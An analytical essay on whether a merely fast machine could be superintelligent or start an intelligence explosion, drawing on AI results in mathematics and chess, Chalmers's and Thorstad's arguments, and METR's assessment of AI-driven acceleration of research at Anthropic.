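Most of these arguments distinguish having more of the same ability from having a better kind of mind. The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi gave a reason to doubt this distinction in a 2024 paper, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that evolution increased the amount of information the brain could take in, remember and process, and that special abilities such as language, logic and an understanding of other minds grew out of this increase. Many researchers have instead tried to explain human intelligence by one such ability that other animals lack.

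One supposedly special ability is recursion, which means putting things inside others of the same kind, such as brackets inside brackets. In a 2020 experiment, Ferrigno, Cheyette, Piantadosi and Cantlon trained participants to touch brackets on a screen in a nested order, then tested them on new combinations. Children aged three to five used nested patterns without further help, as did adults from the United States and from an indigenous group in Bolivia. Monkeys did so too, but only after extra practice, and they may have learned a simpler rule about the order of the symbols. If they did learn to nest, the ability isn't unique to humans, and people are only much better at it.

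If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the difference between chimpanzees and people, which is Bostrom's best example of a difference in quality, came from an increase in quantity. People can write laws and prove theorems, which chimpanzees can't do at all, but they would have gained these abilities by having more of something their ancestors already had. This is a serious problem for the contrast that the 2012 chapter draws between information-processing power and fundamentally new functionality.

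This supports the believers, but it doesn't show that speed is enough. Human neurons aren't much faster than a chimpanzee's. Adding neurons isn't enough either, since the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a person, but no known equivalent of human language. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that information capacity also depends on how neurons connect. That may well be true, but it makes their theory harder to test, because nobody can measure a whale's information capacity as easily as they can count its neurons.

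Capacity is also different from access. A chimpanzee in a library has access to a great deal of information but can use almost none of it. The 2012 paper describes the email machine's access and speed but not how much it could consider at once, which may matter more than either.

Suppose that a gang's mail contains 10,000 tiny clues, such as slightly shorter replies or a small change in when people write, and that each one multiplies the odds of a robbery by 1.002. No reader would notice any of them. If the clues were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 475 million, turning odds of one in a million into 475 to 1 in favor. Real clues overlap a great deal, so the figure would be far lower. But a machine that could weigh thousands of them together might still be confident about a plot when a careful reader of the same mail saw nothing unusual.

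Statisticians already know how to combine odds in this way, so if detectives could have listed the clues beforehand, the machine would only be fast. It would be more than that if it had to pick the clues out of millions of other small details by a method nobody had.

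## Has AI produced new ideas or only faster work?

A detective can rarely show that known methods could not have found a pattern in the mail. Mathematicians can more easily judge what is new, because they publish their methods and can have a computer check every step of a proof. Chess is also a good test, because nobody disputes who won and players have studied one another's games for centuries.

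### Old and new answers to Erdős's questions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters before he died in 1996. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website that marks each one as solved or open. "Open" meant roughly that somebody had searched for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the open problems. These were solutions that other people had already published and that earlier searches had missed.

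This was useful retrieval rather than discovery. Swanson combined two sets of articles to reach a conclusion that was in neither, whereas GPT-5 only had to recognise that an existing paper answered the question. A large enough staff of mathematicians with a good library would have found the same papers, so by the earlier test GPT-5 was only fast.

The next attempts were harder to classify. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced that he believed number 333 was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

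Failing to find an earlier paper doesn't prove that an answer is new, because the search may have missed one. Even when an earlier paper turns up, the AI may not have copied it. GPT-5.2 may have remembered the 1977 solution or worked it out again, and the text of a proof doesn't always show which. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to go through 700 of Bloom's open conjectures. The team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so most of the answers still came from retrieval. In May another DeepMind team's agent solved 9 of 353 problems by itself, for a few hundred dollars each.

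### A random walk through the divisors

That spring, Price got a solution to a 60-year-old problem, number 1196, from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. He has no advanced training in mathematics. World-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. The problem asks how large primitive sets can be, by a measure that gives small numbers more weight. A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21.

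Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the solution also revealed a connection nobody had described before, between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes. A Markov process moves at random, and each step depends only on where it is now. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes Tao's comments.

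In outline, this helps because a random walk through divisors can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The walk starts at a large number and keeps moving to a randomly chosen smaller divisor of the number it is on, for example from 90 to 18, then to 9, then to 3. Each number on the walk divides all the numbers before it, but no member of a primitive set divides another. Of the primitive set 2, 5, 9 and 21, this walk visits only 9. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. If a mathematician can choose the random steps so that the probability of visiting each number is known, that total limits how large the set can be.

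Divisors and random walks were both well known, but Tao considered the connection between them new. Having many mathematicians work on the problem would not have helped until one of them thought of that connection. Tao added that it would be a meaningful contribution well beyond this one problem. That seems a better sign of a new idea than the absence of an earlier paper, because other people can use a real idea elsewhere.

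A result on the unit distance problem passed the same test. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. It used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Within weeks, people had improved the result, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that he would have recommended accepting the proof if a person had submitted it to one of the field's leading journals. Breadth helped, since few people who work on arrangements of points also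 know algebraic number theory well. But plenty of pairs of mathematicians know both fields between them, and none had found the construction.

Other results may owe more to search. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample, found by Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of function built from polynomials can always be run in reverse. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, saying this was exactly what he would expect of AI, because there are a great many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can. He is right that a counterexample explains less than a proof, but blind checking would not get far. There are about 10⁶³ pairs of polynomials in two variables of degree up to ten, even if every coefficient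 must be −1, 0 or 1. Claude presumably had some way to tell which were worth trying.

Most of the hard problems remained unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, for their interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), which would earn a person a good reputation if they did it over a career.

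### Stepanov's method and the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous proof of 2026 is harder to assess because hardly anyone understands it yet. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, about where the zeta function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this by only 38,263. The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get.

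On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written checkers found no errors. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, so it is a poor guide to how many ideas the proof contains.

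Its central idea goes back to 1969, when Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so the equation would have at most 100 solutions. That limit is usually too weak. But if the polynomial has a tenfold zero at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ has at 3, then each solution accounts for ten of the 100 zeros, and there can be at most ten solutions. Calculus makes it possible to build such a polynomial, because a repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative, which measures the slope.

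Whole numbers have no slope, so mathematicians could not directly copy Stepanov's method for the primes. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each link replaces one repetition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. For primes up to X, Claude suggested about √X links, so primes up to a trillion would need about a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. Theta lifts were already a known tool, but using so many in a row takes some imagination.

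The chain gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes, and this limit holds throughout certain long ranges of numbers. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the rest is fairly well understood. A zero in the wrong place would push the sum above the limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.

Claude worked on this with Alpöge. When he graduated in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards it, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

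Mathematicians can't yet say how much of Alpöge and Claude's proof is new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. At first glance, Alpöge and Claude's proof seemed to him to have "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell whether the proof was a deep conceptual breakthrough or a skilful use of existing techniques. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That is good evidence of the proof's breadth, but it doesn't establish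 that the ideas are original.

The explanations are coming slowly. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI models, is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits the hardest part, the arithmetic bound. If mathematicians find that the proof needed a new theory, as many had expected, the case for originality will be much stronger.

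### A new construction and an unexpected exponent

A specialist has already given a verdict on another proof. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which islands are connected by bridges and each island must be painted one of several colours. Each bridge has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some painting satisfies every rule, one can easily find it by picking a colour for the first island, following the bridges, and trying another colour if that leads to a contradiction. But Khot conjectured that, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which no more than 1% can, meaning that a fast method for this would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

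In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture that Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for years. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Few people were better placed to recognise a construction already in the literature. She could still have missed one in a distant field, though people probably checked for that, given the Erdős episode.

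OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication surprised experts in a different way. An n-by-n matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two of them by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81, and others gradually reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier describes how OpenAI's AI first found a method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25, and then proved that no method can do better. For matrices with a million rows, going from 2.37 to 2.25 would reduce the number of steps by a factor of about five, ignoring overheads, which may be large.

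The second half of this result is more interesting here because it takes an argument to show that every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain number of steps. A faster computer can't show this by multiplying more matrices. The limit applies to minds as well as machines, so even a superintelligence couldn't find a method with a smaller exponent.

### Would people have found the same proofs?

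The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on mathematics from the past 50 years, so people's failure to prove it in 167 years is weaker evidence than it seems. Fermat's Last Theorem similarly went unproved for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s with methods that Fermat could not have known.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that just over a month before Alpöge's announcement, Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI. He guessed that a proof would come "maybe 2050", even with people and AI working together. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. Readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. Masullo may still repair the draft, which would provide a human proof to compare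 with the machine's.

An AI company could try to settle the question by keeping its proof of an open problem secret for 20 years and seeing whether mathematicians found one. Success would show that people could do it, but if they failed, a defender of human ability could always ask for another 20 years. Even the proof's existence would have to stay secret, because knowing that a proof exists helps people find one. Barreto and Price noticed something similar in GPT-5.2, which made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved and did better when they made the problem sound easy.

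Nobody can show that people would never have found these proofs, but the test for whether a machine is merely fast doesn't require that. If a staff with today's methods would first have to invent the random walk or the chain of theta lifts, the machine did more than work fast. Stepanov and Wiles did too, so a machine that passes this test has been original in the way good mathematicians are. It has not shown a kind of originality that people lack, which Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello asked believers to describe.

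### Chess without looking ahead

Chess programs traditionally win by calculating millions of positions, so they seem like the clearest case of speed replacing thought. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a neural network that plays without this calculation. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in each position. They then trained the network to predict Stockfish's evaluations. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without calculating the opponent's possible replies.

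The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It had learned to judge a position at a glance, something like the way a master does. It can't have played from memory, because new positions arise in almost every game and its 270 million adjustable numbers are far too few to store every possible one.

The network's judgment came from fast calculation, however. It was trained on about 15 billion of Stockfish's evaluations, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to produce. Training made the results of long calculation routine, much as imagination becomes routine for Good's chess master. The network did not surpass Stockfish, and it did considerably worse against other programs than against people. A team of grandmasters with unlimited time could match its moves, so judged by the quality of those moves, the network is only fast.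 But "mere" processing power is hard to separate from understanding when a machine can turn that power into something so much like understanding.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Stockfish relies a good deal on human chess knowledge to judge positions, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything that the best human players didn't know. They took positions where AlphaZero had preferred one line of play to another and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two lines. Each pattern was a possible concept.

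The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. A concept had to be teachable: an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to be able to learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. It also had to be new, which they judged by comparing the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between strong human players. Four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

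With so few players and puzzles, some of the improvement could be luck or practice. If it was real, AlphaZero used chess concepts that grandmasters had missed but could learn. That would fit Deutsch's view that people can come to understand anything that anyone can. But it is weak evidence for that view, because Schut and colleagues deliberately excluded concepts that were hard to teach, which would have included any that no person could ever grasp.

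The number of games AlphaZero played doesn't fully explain its lead over human players. It played about 44 million games in training, as many as 240 people would play if each played ten a day for 50 years, but people have played billions of games on the internet alone. No single person could learn from all of those, while a single network learned from all of AlphaZero's games. This seems to have been its advantage, and it is closer to capacity than to speed.

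Go players have learned from machines as well. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people in 2016, the professionals' decisions improved and they played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position. Some of these moves were presumably copied from the programs, but copying would not have been worthwhile if the programs had only played human Go faster.

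### First attempts at Epoch AI

The models of late 2026 look much less original in ordinary research. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, gave six of them tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Epoch's staff set both the tasks and the standard, so they may have undervalued approaches they wouldn't have taken. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they could not recognise what their work lacked.

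In August 2026 Claude raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis to at least 67.2%. In the process, it tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*. Maynard saw no path from that work to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the eventual proof took a different route.

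Part of the explanation is probably that a proof either works or fails. Claude could discard 650 ideas because it could find out they were wrong, but no program can check whether a research report's claims are the right ones to make about its data. Brown and colleagues ran into the same limit with repeated attempts. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge supplied some of the missing judgment at the start by choosing which approach to pursue.

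People who build the models describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's findings. One researcher, however, said an AI agent had suggested important ideas. Another still felt more capable than the models of judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

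## Could a machine that is only fast start an intelligence explosion?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a machine's ability to design better machines. The email machine that Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello describe lacks this ability. It could read every message on Earth in a second without improving any computer, because it only looks for crimes and lists suspects. A different machine might help the whole field of AI by combining partial answers from the emails of chip designers and AI researchers, as Swanson did with fish oil.

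An equally fast machine that did AI research might start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers points out that the process need not begin at the human level, as long as the first system can design a better one and its successors can do the same, though he isn't sure that any system below the human level could do this. The email machine fails Good's test because it doesn't do AI research, and making it faster wouldn't change that.

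Suppose instead that somebody simulates the brain of a competent AI researcher and runs it at a thousand times the normal speed. Like Vinge's sped-up prisoner, the simulation would be only fast, and simulating the brain more accurately wouldn't make it more intelligent. Even so, Chalmers thinks simulated brains on fast hardware, or in large groups, might create a machine more intelligent than people much sooner than people could.

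### Two years, one year, six months

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described the speed explosion in a 1985 paper, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a much shorter version in 1996, which Hutter considers the most compelling argument for a Singularity. Computer speed had been doubling about every two years. Yudkowsky asked what would happen once the researchers who achieved this were themselves computers. If a doubling takes two years of work, the first one takes two years. The researchers then run on the new chips, do the next two years of work in one year, and do the two years after that in six months. The total time for all the doublings is

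2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and leave computers roughly a thousand times faster than at the start. The twentieth would take two minutes and leave them a million times faster. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the article as obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

For the researchers inside the machines, each doubling would still take two years of work as they experience time, so the first 20 would take them 40 years. Human engineers who kept up with Moore's law would produce the same computers in 40 years. A speed explosion on its own therefore gives people only what they would have had anyway, 36 years earlier.

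Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion because machines could keep doubling in speed without thinking any better, or become more intelligent with every generation while each generation took decades to design. But he thinks the two processes work particularly well together. Suppose each machine can design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If superintelligence meant 100 times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers uses as an example, reaching it would take 49 generations. At two years per generation, that would take 98 years, but with the doublings in speed it would take less than four. The laws of physics would stop the process before anything became infinite, but Chalmers doubts that human minds are anywhere near those limits.

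### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument relies on the proportionality thesis, his name for the claim that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

The thesis may be false. If a 10% improvement led to one of 5%, and that to one of 2.5%, and so on, the machines would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than people, however many generations there were. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a Singularity. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing could design a computer while an average person designs nothing of importance. This example is suggestive at best,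 because Turing also had an excellent education and could build on decades of other people's mathematics.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers repeats a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains can learn only so much. A designer of machines has an advantage because it can change the learner as well as the lessons. But the parody shows that the proportionality thesis needs evidence of its own, and Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the thesis.

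The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence, because the choice of scale can make an explosion appear or disappear. Suppose three successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale, each ten times better than the last. On a logarithmic scale they score 1, 2 and 3, so the second improvement is proportionally smaller than the first.

### Research speed as a self-amplifying capacity

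Chalmers's other version of the argument avoids part of this problem by not mentioning intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to solve scientific problems. Chalmers assumes that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that the highest G a creator can give a new system rises at least in proportion to the creator's own G. If the first such system has δ times as much G as people do, the nth system in the series has at least δⁿ times as much. If a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, H explodes too.

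This version is useful against critics such as Kelly, who think intelligence has too many dimensions to explode. A machine might have a worse memory than a squirrel and still be good enough at programming to start an intelligence explosion.

Whether G could be the speed at which a machine does AI research depends on whether G′ has a time limit. Without one, doubling a designer's speed would leave G′ unchanged, because a slow designer could eventually create whatever an equally able fast one can. But if G′ covers only what a system can create within a year, a faster designer has an advantage. A time limit seems reasonable, because Chalmers predicts superintelligence within a certain period. Premise 3 also depends on whether G′ has a time limit.

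An intelligence explosion also requires a capacity H that people care about. If faster researchers only ever produced faster chips, the result might be no better than Vinge's dog with a thousand years to think. But AI researchers also look for better methods, and they can build machines with abilities they lack themselves, as DeepMind's researchers did with AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any of them. A researcher that was only fast could likewise build a machine that was more than fast.

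A machine that is only fast might not need brilliant ideas to start an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about three a year. Most of this came from many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. One would expect a very fast researcher of ordinary ability to make small changes like these. If the machine invented an important new method, that would be more than fast work under the earlier test for single outputs. But human researchers invent methods too, so this wouldn't require a kind of ability that people lack.

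### When ideas become harder to find

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who expect a Singularity have not justified their assumptions about growth. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. An explosion usually requires hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that past trends aren't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 model used the population growth of the time to predict that the number of people would become infinite by 2026.

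Economic history partly answers this question. Hutter quotes Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate has therefore risen suddenly at least twice. But these rises happened over thousands of years, and neither went on accelerating without limit.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Moore's law is his most relevant example, because the speed explosion assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research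 that went into each doubling rose by a factor of 18.

Suppose each doubling takes r times as much research as the one before. The doublings then take 2 years, 2(r/2) years, 2(r/2)² years and so on. If r is less than 2, the total is

4 / (2 − r) years.

If r is exactly 2, the extra speed just offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion. If r is more than 2, progress slows down. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an 18-fold increase makes r about 1.14. The decline Thorstad describes is real, but at that rate it would delay this speed explosion by only eight months, from 4 years to about 4.7.

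This calculation doesn't fully answer Thorstad. The rate at which ideas get harder to find may rise sharply as chips approach physical limits, and he reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, while most of the others think it already has. The value of r for AI research as a whole is also unknown. And the calculation assumes faster thinking could replace everything the chip industry spent on research, when much of that money went on equipment and experiments.

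### Experiments and factories

A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the results of experiments. If training a model takes three months on the available chips, thinking faster while it runs doesn't shorten the wait. New chips also have to be manufactured. Hutter expects ordinary factories to make them at first, while the machines design better chips and better factories. Robots can speed up some of this work, but they can't speed up every chemical process or make concrete set in a second.

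A modest delay would change Yudkowsky's sum a great deal. Suppose that each two-year doubling takes a year of research and a year of making the chips, and that only the research speeds up. The research for all future doublings would then fit into two years, but each new generation of chips would still take a year to make. After ten years, computers would be 256 times faster, compared with 32 times under Moore's law. If the chips took only three months to make and the research initially took 21, computers would be about 67 million times faster after ten years. Speed would never become infinite in either case, because each doubling would take at least as long as making the chips, but the second case would still be an explosion by any ordinary standard.

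Software can improve without new chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year and spending on it by 2.5, while efficiency gains in software multiply the effect of both by three, making software the largest factor. Improving it still requires experiments, which take up existing chips. A fast researcher could plan experiments more carefully while it waited, so that fewer failed, but it would still have to run some.

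There is already some evidence about how one bottleneck replaces another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered two interpretations of an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers produced. One was that AI had made coding only moderately faster and that more code was very valuable. The other was that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, but the researchers didn't need 23 times as much code and spent the time they saved on other parts of their work. In the second case, speeding up coding further would achieve very little.

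### Research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 people at the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

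METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training computation faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them with their work and did not yet do it independently. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, took METR to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

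This suggests that a machine doesn't need to surpass researchers to speed up the design of its successors. The successors also did better on the tasks in the index, which is an improvement in something other than speed.

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. If the staff were right but the company as a whole moved only twice as fast, about 45% of the original schedule would consist of things that AI did not speed up at all, such as waiting for training runs. Even an infinitely fast assistant could then only slightly more than double the company's original pace. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside essay from earlier in the year, estimated that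 AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

METR's figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version because it might help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. A new kind of model may also have caused some of the acceleration, whoever did the research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These improved two to three times as fast as other models. This can't be the whole explanation at Anthropic, which already had reasoning models for part of METR's earlier period.

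Estimates of how fast AI development is accelerating could also be too low. METR thought that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also found that public models were quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

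Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. In the statement ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish said only that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the policy.

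Even if METR's estimate is right, one doubling of the rate of progress is not an explosion. An explosion would require the faster research to speed up research again, by enough to outweigh the harder problems and the waiting. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. A second doubling in much less than a year would be far stronger evidence of an explosion.

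People could also decide to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to a Singularity was deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation, rather than any limit on intelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed.

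Even if Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello are right about the email machine, the main reason for expecting an explosion remains. Their argument works against someone who thinks that enough data and speed already amount to ultraintelligence. But Good's argument requires only a first machine that can help to design a better one, and competent researchers already do that at human speed. Premise 4, which says that an ultraintelligent machine must have fundamentally new functionality, could be true of the last machine in the series even if the first was merely fast. To rule out an explosion, Bringsjord and his co-authors would have to show that harder problems or slow experiments would stop faster research before it produced an ultraintelligent machine, and their footnote discusses neither.
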